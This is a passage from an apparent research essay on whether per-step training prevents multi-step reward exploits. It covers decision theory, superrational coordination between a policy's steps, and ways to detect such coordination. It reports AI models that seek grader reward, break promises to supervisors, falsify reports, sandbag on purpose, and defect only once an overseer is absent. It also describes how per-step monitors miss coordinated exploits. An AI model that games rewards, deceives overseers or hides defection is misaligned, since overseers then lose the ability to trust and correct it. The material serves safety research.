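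In the example, suppose a policy believes that with probability p someone will later reward it by an amount R for having written easy tests. It prefers easy tests if

p · R > 0.1

With a promised reward of 100, a probability above one in a thousand is enough, unless the policy stops valuing additional reward above some ceiling. So a policy that cares about only one of its actions could contribute to a plan that runs for years, as long as it doesn't mind when the reward comes. *Fitness-Seekers* mentions the speculative case of a policy that expects future AIs to take control and reward the earlier ones that helped. Mallen counts such a policy as a schemer because it would behave like one.

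This may be rare. Mallen expects many fitness-seekers to be short-sighted in calendar time as well, because only fairly immediate consequences affected their training. The promise also has to be credible. For AI systems that monitor other AI systems, Mallen suggests that developers could delete the records so that nobody can later reinforce a particular output, though a monitor might still respond to other kinds of promise. Per-step training would discourage a policy from acting on such offers only if they came up during training and acting on them lowered its reward, so it gives no protection against an offer that first appears after release.

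### Whether reward becomes an aim at all

Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and needn't become something the agent wants. He imagines an AI whose training has reinforced its thoughts about trash. The AI works out that pressing a certain button would trigger the same reinforcement. But its training never reinforced thoughts about obtaining reinforcement, so it has no motive to press the button.

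On this view, per-step training strengthens whatever made the policy write thorough tests, which might be an interest in edge cases or a liking for long answers. Those traits, along with habits the policy had before, then determine what it does when a set-up step would lose it little reward. This still leaves some risk, because a policy with no interest in reward can have a goal that extends past the present step, such as finishing the project, and easy tests may serve that goal.

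The main reply is that wherever a grader's judgement differs from the task as described, a policy that works out what the grader rewards will outscore one that just does the task, and training will reinforce that way of thinking. Turner's argument is strongest when such thoughts never occur early enough for training to reinforce them. This was plausible for game-playing networks with no concept of reward, but is much less plausible for language models, which are trained on text about reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that two training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts on tasks designed to reveal such reasoning. It also cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour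 and lowered its training reward.

Reward hacking by itself is poor evidence of whether a policy pursues reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the boat-racing agent that drove in circles hacked its reward without any concept of reward. Conversely, a model may notice that it could hard-code the expected test results and decline only because a grader would probably catch it. That model seeks reward even though it behaves as intended. A policy that writes thorough tests throughout per-step training could also be doing so to get reward.

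### The 2026 study of reward-seeking

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a policy that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' wishes. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed to match.

They fine-tuned two copies of each model on about 9,200 invented documents per copy, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then get the same coding tasks, and the measure is

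(rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers loops)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The documents describe only what each party likes and never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers included an opposing preference because, in early trials, the documents described only one party and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers then couldn't tell whose preference a model was following.

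They repeated the procedure with two other points of coding style, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of users. As a check, they trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure always correctly identified which party a version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

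The main results come from four checkpoints of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others.

The researchers then instilled beliefs about honesty. In one version the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other the roles are reversed. The test was a task that the model can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The promise was broken at these rates:

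| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The 87 percent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded results had little effect on its behavior. The 9 percent is more striking, because the late checkpoint mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying regulatory reports.

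The measure also rose in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The models sometimes failed to recall the instilled beliefs while they worked, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may not seek reward, or training on the documents may not have instilled the beliefs.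 Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to make the method reliable.

The study measures whether models seek reward, but not how far ahead that reward lies. The documents specify what the grader likes, but not whether it scores each step or the whole task. The model gives a single answer on the short Python tasks, so it would choose the same coding style whether it sought reward for the current step, reward for the episode, or deployment. The definition of reward-seeking also covers both models that please the grader as an end in itself and models that do so for some later purpose. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same research team, acknowledges that the results fit both kinds, though it describes current reward-seeking as probably the first. It proposes to test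 for the second by changing what a model believes about the grader's power over the model's long-term goals.

In the promise task, the model needs administrator rights to use a certain tool, and the supervisor grants them only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model must make the promise to get the rights and break it to finish the task, so if the grader rewards a finished task, the two steps together fit the definition of a multi-step exploit. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint had already decided to break the promise when it made it, which suggests an aim that extends at least to the end of the task. But the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, and their percentages count every broken promise, including any that the model meant to keep when it made them. They report no per-step training for any model in the study, so it remains unknown whether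 such training would have shortened the reach of that aim.

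## Coordination between a policy's own successive choices

Even a policy that seeks only the present step's reward, the narrowest aim that per-step training could instil, might take a set-up step because of how it reasons about itself. Each step can be treated as a separate agent that cares only about its own reward. These agents all run the same policy, and they know it. A set-up step is a favour from one agent to the next. An agent that does this favour may conclude that its predecessor, which reasons in the same way, has probably done the same for it. The agents can therefore cooperate although none of them cares about the future.

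### The button example

*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a simple example of coordination between successive choices. An agent can press a button or refrain. Pressing gives the agent a reward of 1 and reduces the next agent's reward by 10, while refraining gives no reward. The developers want agents that press, because refraining gives up reward now for more later, as a set-up step in a multi-step exploit does.

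A causal reasoner counts only the effects of its own action. Its predecessor has already acted, so the reasoner can't change whether that earlier choice brings a penalty. Pressing earns 1 more than refraining either way, so the causal reasoner presses.

An evidential reasoner asks what reward to expect given each action, and its own action is evidence about its predecessor's. Let r be the probability that the predecessor refrained if the agent refrains, and s the probability that the predecessor refrained if the agent presses. The expected rewards are

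refraining: −10 · (1 − r)

pressing: 1 − 10 · (1 − s)

Refraining is better when 10r − 10 > 10s − 9, which simplifies to

r − s > 0.1

The agent therefore doesn't have to be confident that its predecessor is like it. It is enough if the probability that the predecessor refrained rises from 50 to 61 percent when the agent refrains. With perfect correlation, refraining earns 0 and pressing earns −9. (One sentence of the post says that agents accept this argument and "press the button", but it is an argument for refraining.) The condition has the same form as the one for learning rules that credit an action for its predecessor's effects, except that the correlation is now in the policy's beliefs about itself rather than in the training data.

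### Why the argument weakens within an episode

In the tests-and-code example, no earlier step could have raised the first step's reward, and the second step comes too late to raise it. Superrationality therefore gives an evidential reasoner that seeks only its own step's reward no reason to start this exploit. It writes thorough tests, just as a causal reasoner does.

The long project, in which every step writes code for the previous step's tests and new tests for the next step, is more like the button case. An evidential reasoner needs a shift in probability of more than 0.2, the same threshold as for a learning rule that pools past rewards. But the first step still has nothing to gain from cooperating, so it writes thorough tests. If the second step knows that it is second, it can predict this, and its own choice gives it no new evidence about the first step's. It therefore writes thorough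 tests too, and the same reasoning ends cooperation at each later step in turn. A step that is unsure how the earlier ones reasoned might still treat its choice as evidence, so this result depends on how well the steps know each other's reasoning.

Observation removes the correlation more directly. When the policy writes code for a set of tests, it can normally see those tests, and what it does next doesn't change whether they are easy or thorough. The two conditional probabilities are therefore both 1 if the tests are easy and both 0 if they are thorough, so their difference is zero.

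The same thing happens in a variant of Newcomb's problem that *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses to show how observations should affect a decision. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in one of them only if it expected the person to take just that box after seeing the money. An ordinary evidential reasoner who sees the million takes both boxes, because the choice no longer gives any evidence about what they contain.

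A policy can coordinate its steps within an episode only if it is unsure where it is in the sequence or chooses as if it had not yet observed anything.

### Uncertainty about position

Suppose the input at each step of the long project shows neither the step's number nor what came before it. If the project has N steps and the current step is equally likely to be any of them, the probability that another step came before it is (N − 1)/N. If choices across steps are perfectly correlated, writing easy tests loses 0.1 and is associated with an expected gain of 0.5 · (N − 1)/N. At N = 2 the gain is already 0.25, so the evidential reasoner writes easy tests.

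Uncertainty about which step it occupies can lead even a causal reasoner to cooperate. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this "anthropic uncertainty" and changes the button so that pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability q to being one of those later agents expects 1 − 10q from pressing, so it refrains once q exceeds 0.1. Because its own press might harm it, it doesn't need to believe that other agents reason as it does.

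The post's other case is a prisoner's dilemma between two short-sighted players. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Now suppose there is an even chance that the players' actions get swapped. If one chooses to cooperate and the other chooses to defect, each can expect 0.5. A player then expects 1 from cooperating and 0.5 from defecting if the other cooperates, and 0.5 from cooperating and −1 from defecting if the other defects, so a selfish player cooperates whatever the other does.

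A language model usually has this kind of information within an episode. It can distinguish writing tests from writing the program, and the transcript usually shows how far the work has got. An agent that keeps only its last few interactions has less information, but it can still see the files that earlier steps left. A model is more likely to lack information about whether it is being trained or has been deployed. That uncertainty could affect a policy that expects different rewards in the two situations, but it doesn't by itself create an obligation between one step and the next.

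### Choosing as if nothing had been observed

An updateless agent picks the rule that would have been best to adopt before it observed anything, then follows that rule whatever it sees. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, it takes only the box with the million, because agents whose rule is to take just that box are the ones who find the million there.

Updateless reasoning can bring back even the two-step exploit. Before an agent knows which step it is, its expected reward is the average over the steps, which is (0.8 + 1.0)/2 = 0.9 with easy tests and (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 with thorough ones. The agent therefore adopts the rule of writing easy tests and follows it even if it turns out to be the first step, which loses 0.1 and gets nothing back. When the number of steps is fixed, the rule with the highest average reward also has the highest total. Such a policy behaves exactly like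 one that maximizes reward over the whole episode, although it has only the single-step aim that per-step training is meant to produce.

In the long project, the three kinds of reasoner would write these tests if each sought only its own step's reward:

| What the step knows | Causal | Evidential | Updateless, even about its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the first step | Thorough | Thorough | Easy |
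| It is a later step and sees the earlier tests | Thorough | Thorough | Easy |
| It knows neither its position nor the earlier tests | Thorough | Easy, if the correlation is strong enough | Easy |

The last column requires a strong assumption about the agent. An agent that ignores what it has seen of its predecessor's work, but still takes into account that it is the first of two steps, would write thorough tests. To write easy tests, it has to care about the reward of whichever step it might have been, which is hard to distinguish from caring about the reward of every step.

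*Open Problems with Myopia* also describes a counterfactual mugging, in which a later agent gives up reward to benefit an earlier one. The later agent has two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives it a reward of 1, and the second gives it −1 and the previous agent 10. An agent that knows it exists gets more reward by pressing the first. However, the previous agent may have simulated or predicted the later agent to decide whether to let it exist. If the later agent thinks it may be inside that simulation, or chooses as if it didn't yet know that it exists, it may press the second button.

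The policy otherwise has no incentive to write easy tests, but it might write them if the program it wrote later could raise the reward for the tests in return. Per-step training normally prevents this, because the overseer fixes the reward for the tests before the program exists. An overseer who revised that reward after seeing the program would make this possible, so the rule against basing approval on observed consequences is useful here as well.

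### How training acts on superrational reasoning

Training doesn't have to produce any of these ideal reasoners. Per-step reward penalizes easy tests regardless of the argument that led to them, and because a model's reasoning is part of the step, the update also makes that argument less likely. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* concludes that policy gradients teach reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and refuse counterfactual muggings, as long as training contains similar situations and nobody selects between whole policies.

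A 2026 post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, reports a direct test on Kimi K2.6, an open language model. The model faced 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In one, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection earned 0. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses, scored each by its average result against the others, and reinforced it by its score minus the group's mean.

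In a large group where a share q cooperates, cooperating earns 2q − 1 and defecting earns 2q, with a mean of q. Subtracting this mean gives cooperators a credit of q − 1, which is never positive, and defectors a credit of q, which is never negative. The rule favours defection even though the average score falls as defection spreads.

In a transcript from the first training step, the model changes its mind several times before deciding to hold its price, reasoning that an identical copy will do the same. After 70 steps, training had converged on defection, and the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. The researchers also used DTBench, a benchmark of Newcomb-like problems that, according to the research group Epoch AI, has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 that probe attitudes. On the attitude questions, 24 of the model's answers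 moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way.

The new opinion depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, the trained model answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none. When they asked whether the online forum LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes.

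The experiment supports the view that crediting single actions penalises superrational reasoning, and it shows that the effect can extend to questions outside the training task. But the researchers chose a simple environment where the effect would be easy to observe. The prompts described the dilemma explicitly, and the copies acted at the same time. In a coding project, the small loss of reward from helping the next step would be one influence among many, so the push towards causal reasoning would be weaker and noisier.

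By contrast, training a team of agents on the team's total reward reinforces cooperation, because two cooperators earn 2 between them, a mixed pair earns 1 and two defectors earn 0. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors suggests that AI companies probably train subagents this way. A model could acquire a disposition to cooperate from that training and carry it into per-step training.

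Per-step training removes the disposition to coordinate across steps only where it lowers reward during training. If easy and thorough tests earn the same reward, an evidential reasoner that doesn't know its position will prefer easy tests given even the slightest correlation between its choices, and the policy gradient won't correct this. If a model has no reason to think about its other steps until after release, its conclusions about them will never have been scored in training. The commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* remains worried about anthropic arguments for a related reason. An agent that tries to please whoever might be simulating it will mostly do what training rewards, so training has little to correct.

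### The overseer's decision theory

Under MONA, the overseer's decision theory also matters. By Oesterheld's result, it overrides the agent's, because a score given before the outcome depends only on the action and what the overseer already knows. Causal and evidential agents therefore rank the available actions the same way.

Suppose an overseer of the button has noticed that the predecessor refrained in 90 percent of cases where the agent refrains, but in only 30 percent of cases where the agent presses. If the overseer scores each action by the average reward that accompanies it, refraining gets −10 · 0.1 = −1 and pressing gets 1 − 10 · 0.7 = −6, so even a causal agent will learn to refrain. If the overseer instead holds the predecessor's choice fixed and measures the difference the action makes, pressing scores 1 higher than refraining.

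Oesterheld's proof doesn't show that an overseer who reasons causally makes the policy's own decision theory irrelevant over several steps, because it covers only single decisions. It also sets aside the purely logical dependence between an agent and its copy, although Oesterheld expects the result to extend to that case. Over several steps, the approval a step can earn also depends on the state the previous step left. An agent that can't see this state could again treat its own choice as evidence about it. Oesterheld also notes that choosing a whole policy in advance sometimes gives a different answer from choosing each action as it comes up, which is the difference that updateless reasoning uses.

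### Decision theories that would rule coordination out

Another approach is to build agents that can't reason their way into cooperation. *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would always defect against its copies and renege on deals that rest on mutual prediction. It would never doubt who it is, accept a counterfactual mugging, turn itself into another kind of agent, or create one.

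Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but not the last, because a causal agent does worse than other agents in many Newcomb-like problems and so has a reason to rebuild itself. That matters less for a step that seeks only its own reward, since it gains nothing by changing how later steps decide. A commenter doubted that developers could shape an agent's beliefs precisely enough to meet the requirement about identity. An agent can be quite sure who it is and still believe that it lives in a simulation.

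Causal decision theory also leaves an agent free to plan through its effects on others. Hubinger and Shimi (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, tried to close that route too. LCDT, or lonely causal decision theory, works as follows:

1. The agent starts from a causal graph of its situation in which labels mark the decisions of agents.
2. On every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, it cuts the last arrow. Its own later decisions count as another agent's.
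3. It fills each gap with a fixed prior about what it will do, so the other agents' behaviour no longer varies with its actual choice.
4. It picks the action with the best consequences in the altered graph.

The agent uses the altered graph only to choose, and can go on learning from an accurate one.

Hubinger and Shimi test the theory on a problem about hiding bad intentions. An agent doesn't know whether it is at one of N training positions, where an overseer watches, or at one of M positions after release. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, and defecting after release earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent to the next position, with no memory of the previous one.

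Suppose N and M are both 1 and the agent wants the whole run's reward. If it defects with probability x at each position, its expected reward is x + 4x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 5/8. With ten positions after release, the best x falls to about 0.24, so the agent hides more when it can gain more reward after release. An LCDT agent assumes that its actions cannot influence the overseer. Only the positions after release affect its choice, and defecting is best at those positions, so it always defects and the overseer catches it in training.

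In the MONA tasks, LCDT's effect on a policy that maximizes reward over the whole episode would depend on how the set-up step raises later reward. A slanted loan summary does so only through the decision to accept or reject, which LCDT treats as another agent's, so the policy would have no incentive to slant the summary or to make it informative. But easy tests raise the code reward directly, because any given program passes more of them. If the policy's prior is that its later self will write code for simple inputs only, easy tests still give an expected reward 0.4 higher, and LCDT doesn't stop the exploit. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge the general problem with the example of an agent that starts a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to carry on.

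LCDT has other costs:

- The agent is indifferent to human approval, because the approval comes from another agent's decision. It can't even ask a person to open a door. For the same reason, it would ignore the approval that MONA depends on, unless the overseer appeared in its graph as a mere mechanism.
- The protection depends on the labels. If the agent models a person as a collection of parts, none of which counts as an agent, it is free to deceive that person.
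- The prior has no obvious source. In the discussion of the post, one reader pointed out that an agent that expects to do nothing from now on won't make plans, but won't think a problem through either. If it expects to carry on as before, long-term planning returns.
- Its predictions can contradict each other. An LCDT agent that burns someone's kite still expects the person to go on flying it. The same reader who raised this example suggested that such an agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its later self will act the same regardless.

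Hubinger accepted the contradictions because the proposed use was to imitate a trusted reasoning process, not to act in the world. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), Hubinger later called LCDT a proof of concept and doubted that a final solution would look much like it, because the concept of an agent takes so much to specify. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a system whose plans have well-chosen distant effects must contain reasoning about those effects somewhere. Hubinger agreed, but held that a system can reason about distant effects solely to work out which action to produce, without having those effects as its goal. Such a system would be as safe as the process it imitates. Neither the dumb decision theory nor LCDT includes a method for training a neural network to use it.

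### How language models reason about copies of themselves

Language models already use superrational arguments. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent, in 7 of 10 samples, and then less often as similarity rose further.

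In their written reasoning, the models regularly cited their own payoff and rarely the joint payoff. At high similarity, up to 96 percent of this reasoning contained superrational arguments. The models cooperated out of self-interest, because they expected the other player to choose as they did. The same pattern could link a policy's choices across the steps of an episode.

Some of the cooperation depended less on similarity itself. Three models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. Cooperation was also much harder to get in a game with more than two players, although each agent in the button example depends on only one other agent.

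Kundu and colleagues also found that models judge another model to be highly similar to themselves after reading its reasoning. A model in the middle of an episode often reads its own earlier reasoning, so it has good reason to expect that it reasons similarly at each step. But the same text usually shows what the model chose earlier, which leaves an ordinary evidential reasoner nothing to infer about that choice.

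It therefore matters whether models are updateless. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in all 100 samples when the Kimi experimenters asked them for the correct decision theory. An agent following this theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, it takes only the box with the million. Existing benchmark results give little evidence about whether models would act on this theory. Emery Cooper reviewed 17 DTBench questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully give the evidential answer, and found only two where ordinary and updateless evidential reasoning clearly give different answers.

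Models may also endorse a decision theory without applying it consistently. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from 2025, every model took one box. Pilot results suggested that fewer would cooperate with a copy of themselves, even though the two problems have much the same structure.

Models also show signs of reasoning about position in the way the altered button requires. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, included the Sleeping Beauty problem. In this problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase the memory of any earlier waking. The "thirders" of the title give heads a probability of one third on waking, because they count each possible waking as a position they might be in. An agent that counts possible steps in the same way would assign much of its probability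 to the later steps of a long sequence.

Since DTBench appeared in 2024, more capable models have tended to favour evidential answers more, which looks odd if reinforcement learning teaches causal reasoning. One of the benchmark's developers, commenting on the Kimi experiment, took the trend as a sign that companies don't yet do much training that rewards defecting against copies. If so, per-step training would usually start from a policy already inclined to cooperate with itself.

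A model's behavior toward a copy of itself may not reflect superrationality. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses recent incidents in which OpenAI agents seemed to give up some of their own chance of success to help a group of near-duplicates. The agents may have valued the group for its own sake, shared goals that another agent's success would serve, or found it easy to predict each other. Perrault and Wilder consider the public evidence too limited to decide between these explanations.

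In Perrault and Wilder's simulation, a model pays 10 credits a round to keep running and chooses which tasks it will do and which will go to either another model or its own continuation. The continuation is the closest analogue in these studies to the next step of an episode. They conclude that different models cooperate for substantively different reasons, and that reframing the task in the prompt can dramatically change what the same model does.

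## How to test a trained policy for coordination between steps

A policy may write easy tests from habit, by accident, to raise the score of its later program, or because it predicts that its other steps will do the same. The tests look alike in all these cases, so to find the cause, researchers have to change one thing about the episode and see how the policy's choices and reward change.

In a multi-step exploit, at least two steps are necessary and none is enough alone. A researcher can check this by replacing one step at a time with honest work. For example, if a corner-cutting program scores well only against the easy tests the policy wrote, the gain depends on both the program and the tests. An episode of 20 steps has 190 pairs to check, so it makes sense to start with steps whose outputs affect a later score, such as tests, logs or summaries.

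An exploit that fits within one step should appear whether or not training passes later reward back to earlier steps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a model to reply to patients using two methods. In the first, the model wrote a single reply to an existing conversation and was scored on it. In the second, it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and received their average score. With both methods, the policy exploited the same patterns, and its score kept rising while its performance on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. These exploits probably needed no preparation in an earlier turn.

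### Replacing the second step with an untrained model

On the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the trained agent with a frozen model for the decision step and had it decide from the trained agent's summaries. The share of the agent's reward lost through this replacement, called the learned decision advantage, ended at roughly 50 percent for both kinds of training. For ordinary training, it started low because the early exploit needed little coordination. It rose as the agent became better at decoding its own summaries and the frozen model did worse with them.

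The agent from per-step training reached 50 percent without exploiting anything. If it earned 0.4, the most that an applicant's finances allow, then the frozen model earned about 0.2. That means the agent decided 70 percent of applications correctly and the frozen model 60 percent. This difference can arise without a secret code, because the frozen model had never learned the unbiased rule, which was to accept whenever income exceeded expenses, by however little. It might reject a teacher with $355 a year to spare, whom the trained agent would accept.

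A high score therefore shows that training improved the second step, but not that the second step relies on anything special in the first. To test for that reliance, a researcher can also replace the writer of the summary. The rewards below are invented, but they give both agents the measured advantage of 50 percent.

| Writes the summary | Makes the decision | Honest agent | Exploiting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
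| Trained | Trained | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Trained | Untrained | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Untrained | Trained | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Untrained | Untrained | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Training the decision-maker adds 0.2 to the honest agent's reward, whoever writes the summary. It adds 0.4 to the exploiting agent's reward when that agent writes its own summaries, but only 0.1 when someone else writes them. The 0.3 difference is the part of the reward that depends on coordination between the two steps.

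Even that part can be innocent, because a writer might always put the gap between income and expenses in the first line, and the reader might learn to look there. The researcher would therefore have to repeat the nationality swap for each pairing. If the decisions depend on nationality when the agent reads its own summaries, but much less when either the writer or the reader is untrained, the two steps are coordinating to use nationality, which the designer forbade.

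### Changing what the later step can earn

Two steps that fit together by accident also pass the replacement test, because their reward depends on the combination regardless of why the policy chose it. A researcher can test whether the policy takes the first step to get the later reward by removing that reward and leaving the first step unchanged. For example, the researcher could state in the prompt that hidden tests will grade the program instead of the policy's own, or that the task ends once the tests are written. The policy should then stop writing easy tests if it wrote them to raise its program's score, but continue if it wrote them from habit.

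The test takes many episodes if the exploit is rare. A researcher needs about 600 episodes with each prompt to distinguish a rate of 5 percent from one of 2 percent, using the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The policy also has to believe the announcement. The study of contrasting beliefs about graders used invented documents to achieve this. Apollo Research, in a list of open problems, suggests writing the belief directly into the model's reasoning, which takes fewer resources but might not work if the model reasons without putting everything into words. Altering beliefs can also have side effects. When the researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that a high benchmark score would lead its developers to make it unlearn abilities, the model sometimes concluded that this had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it thought it wasn't smart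 enough. They propose comparing the original and altered models on many unrelated prompts. Here, that comparison would check whether the new belief changed much besides the policy's behavior on the tests.

### Asking models about time preference

Asking a model whether it prefers a small reward now or a larger one later takes much less work. The "Myopic Reward" set in a 2022 collection of test questions by Perez and colleagues does this. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran this set and five others on open reasoning models, ten times per prompt. Depending on the model and the set, between 23 and 88 percent of prompts produced both answers across the ten runs. Small differences in wording can matter. On one request that a model might refuse, it was 70 percent likely to comply after starting its reasoning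 with "Okay, so I need to" and 40 percent likely after "Alright, so I need to".

More recent tests borrow from economics. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-item questionnaire in which people choose between amounts of money at different delays. Economists commonly model the answers by treating an amount A after D days as worth

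A / (1 + k·D)

today, where a larger k means more impatience. Human controls had a k of about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 to them. The language models stayed below 0.005, which makes it worth at least $87. But the results were unstable. Reasoning in writing made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

The researchers also offered the smaller model a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the first option met the deadline, but the model chose the second about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Several frontier models chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. These models can evidently reason about deadlines, but the test doesn't measure how much weight they give to later reward.

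These answers don't measure what per-step training is meant to change. The questions concern dollars and days, while a short-sighted policy ignores the reward for its next step, which may be two seconds away. A model could prefer $100 next month and still write thorough tests whenever easy ones would lower its reward for the current step. It may also answer as it expects people to answer. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model asked about its answers to such questions replied that it had estimated a typical human discount rate and had no preference of its own, though that explanation is also only a stated answer.

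Models often describe their own habits inaccurately, even on ordinary tasks. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' descriptions of how they work with records of what they did, such as whether they asked the user questions before starting. The descriptions matched a model's most common behaviour on only about half of 23 traits. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that the difference between stated and actual preferences depends on how researchers ask.

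A better test has the model choose between tasks and then carry out the one it chose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models this way in *AI Revealed Preferences* and found that they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Few models would be likely to report this tendency about themselves.

The same method could measure how much weight a policy gives to the reward for its next step. In a real task with announced rewards, a researcher would have the policy choose between honest work and a set-up step that loses c now and gains b at the next step. A policy that gives the next reward a weight w takes the set-up step when c is less than w·b, so the researcher can estimate w by varying c and b to find the ratio c/b at which the policy switches. If b is 0.5 and the policy takes set-up steps that lose up to 0.05 but no more, w is about 0.1.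 A policy without a clear switching point is probably not choosing by trading off the two rewards.

### Judging steps and reviewing whole episodes

An overseer who scores one step at a time may have no reason to object to any part of an exploit. In the loan task, the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 while the agent passed nationality from one step to the next. Each summary looked ordinary, and each decision followed sensibly from the summary.

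Later steps can show what an earlier one was for. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a language model scored 2,849 actions by agents, first with only the episode so far visible and then with the whole episode. Seeing the whole episode changed an action's rank among the options by 3.3 places on average. In one household task, the model scored opening a microwave higher when it could see that the agent later heated a mug in it. A reviewer might similarly recognise a step that sets up an exploit by seeing that the agent later benefited from it.

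Reviewers who check for coordination between steps use knowledge of what happened later in the episode, which MONA has to keep out of approval. A developer who wants the protection of both MONA and full-episode review can score steps for training without hindsight and review complete episodes separately, with no effect on the reward.

The reviewer's instructions also matter. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on faulty runs in which the fault did not change the agent's final reply. A judge that saw only the reply flagged these runs no more often than faultless versions of them. A judge that saw and checked every step separated the two completely. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the difference in flagging rates fell to 69 percentage points. Checking each step separately would not be enough to catch an exploit made of acceptable steps. The reviewer would have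 to check which later scores each step affected.

Reviewing one whole episode sometimes isn't enough to reveal coordination. A gloomy summary followed by a rejection looks normal until a reviewer compares applicants with similar finances. If 60 percent of English applicants and 40 percent of Welsh ones got gloomy summaries, comparing about a hundred of each would usually reveal the difference. Comparison also helps detect less subtle cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 detected 63 percent of exploits when it could compare episodes and 45 percent when it judged each alone.

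Published results on automatic reviewers vary enormously:

- In *RH-Detect* (2026), the best language models were right about more than 93 percent of transcripts overall. The four strongest lost 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points on the two sources with long runs of tool use.
- In *BenchShield* (2026), a judge that saw the task, the transcript and the result was right only 36.4 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The transcript didn't show whether an attempted exploit had actually influenced the reward.
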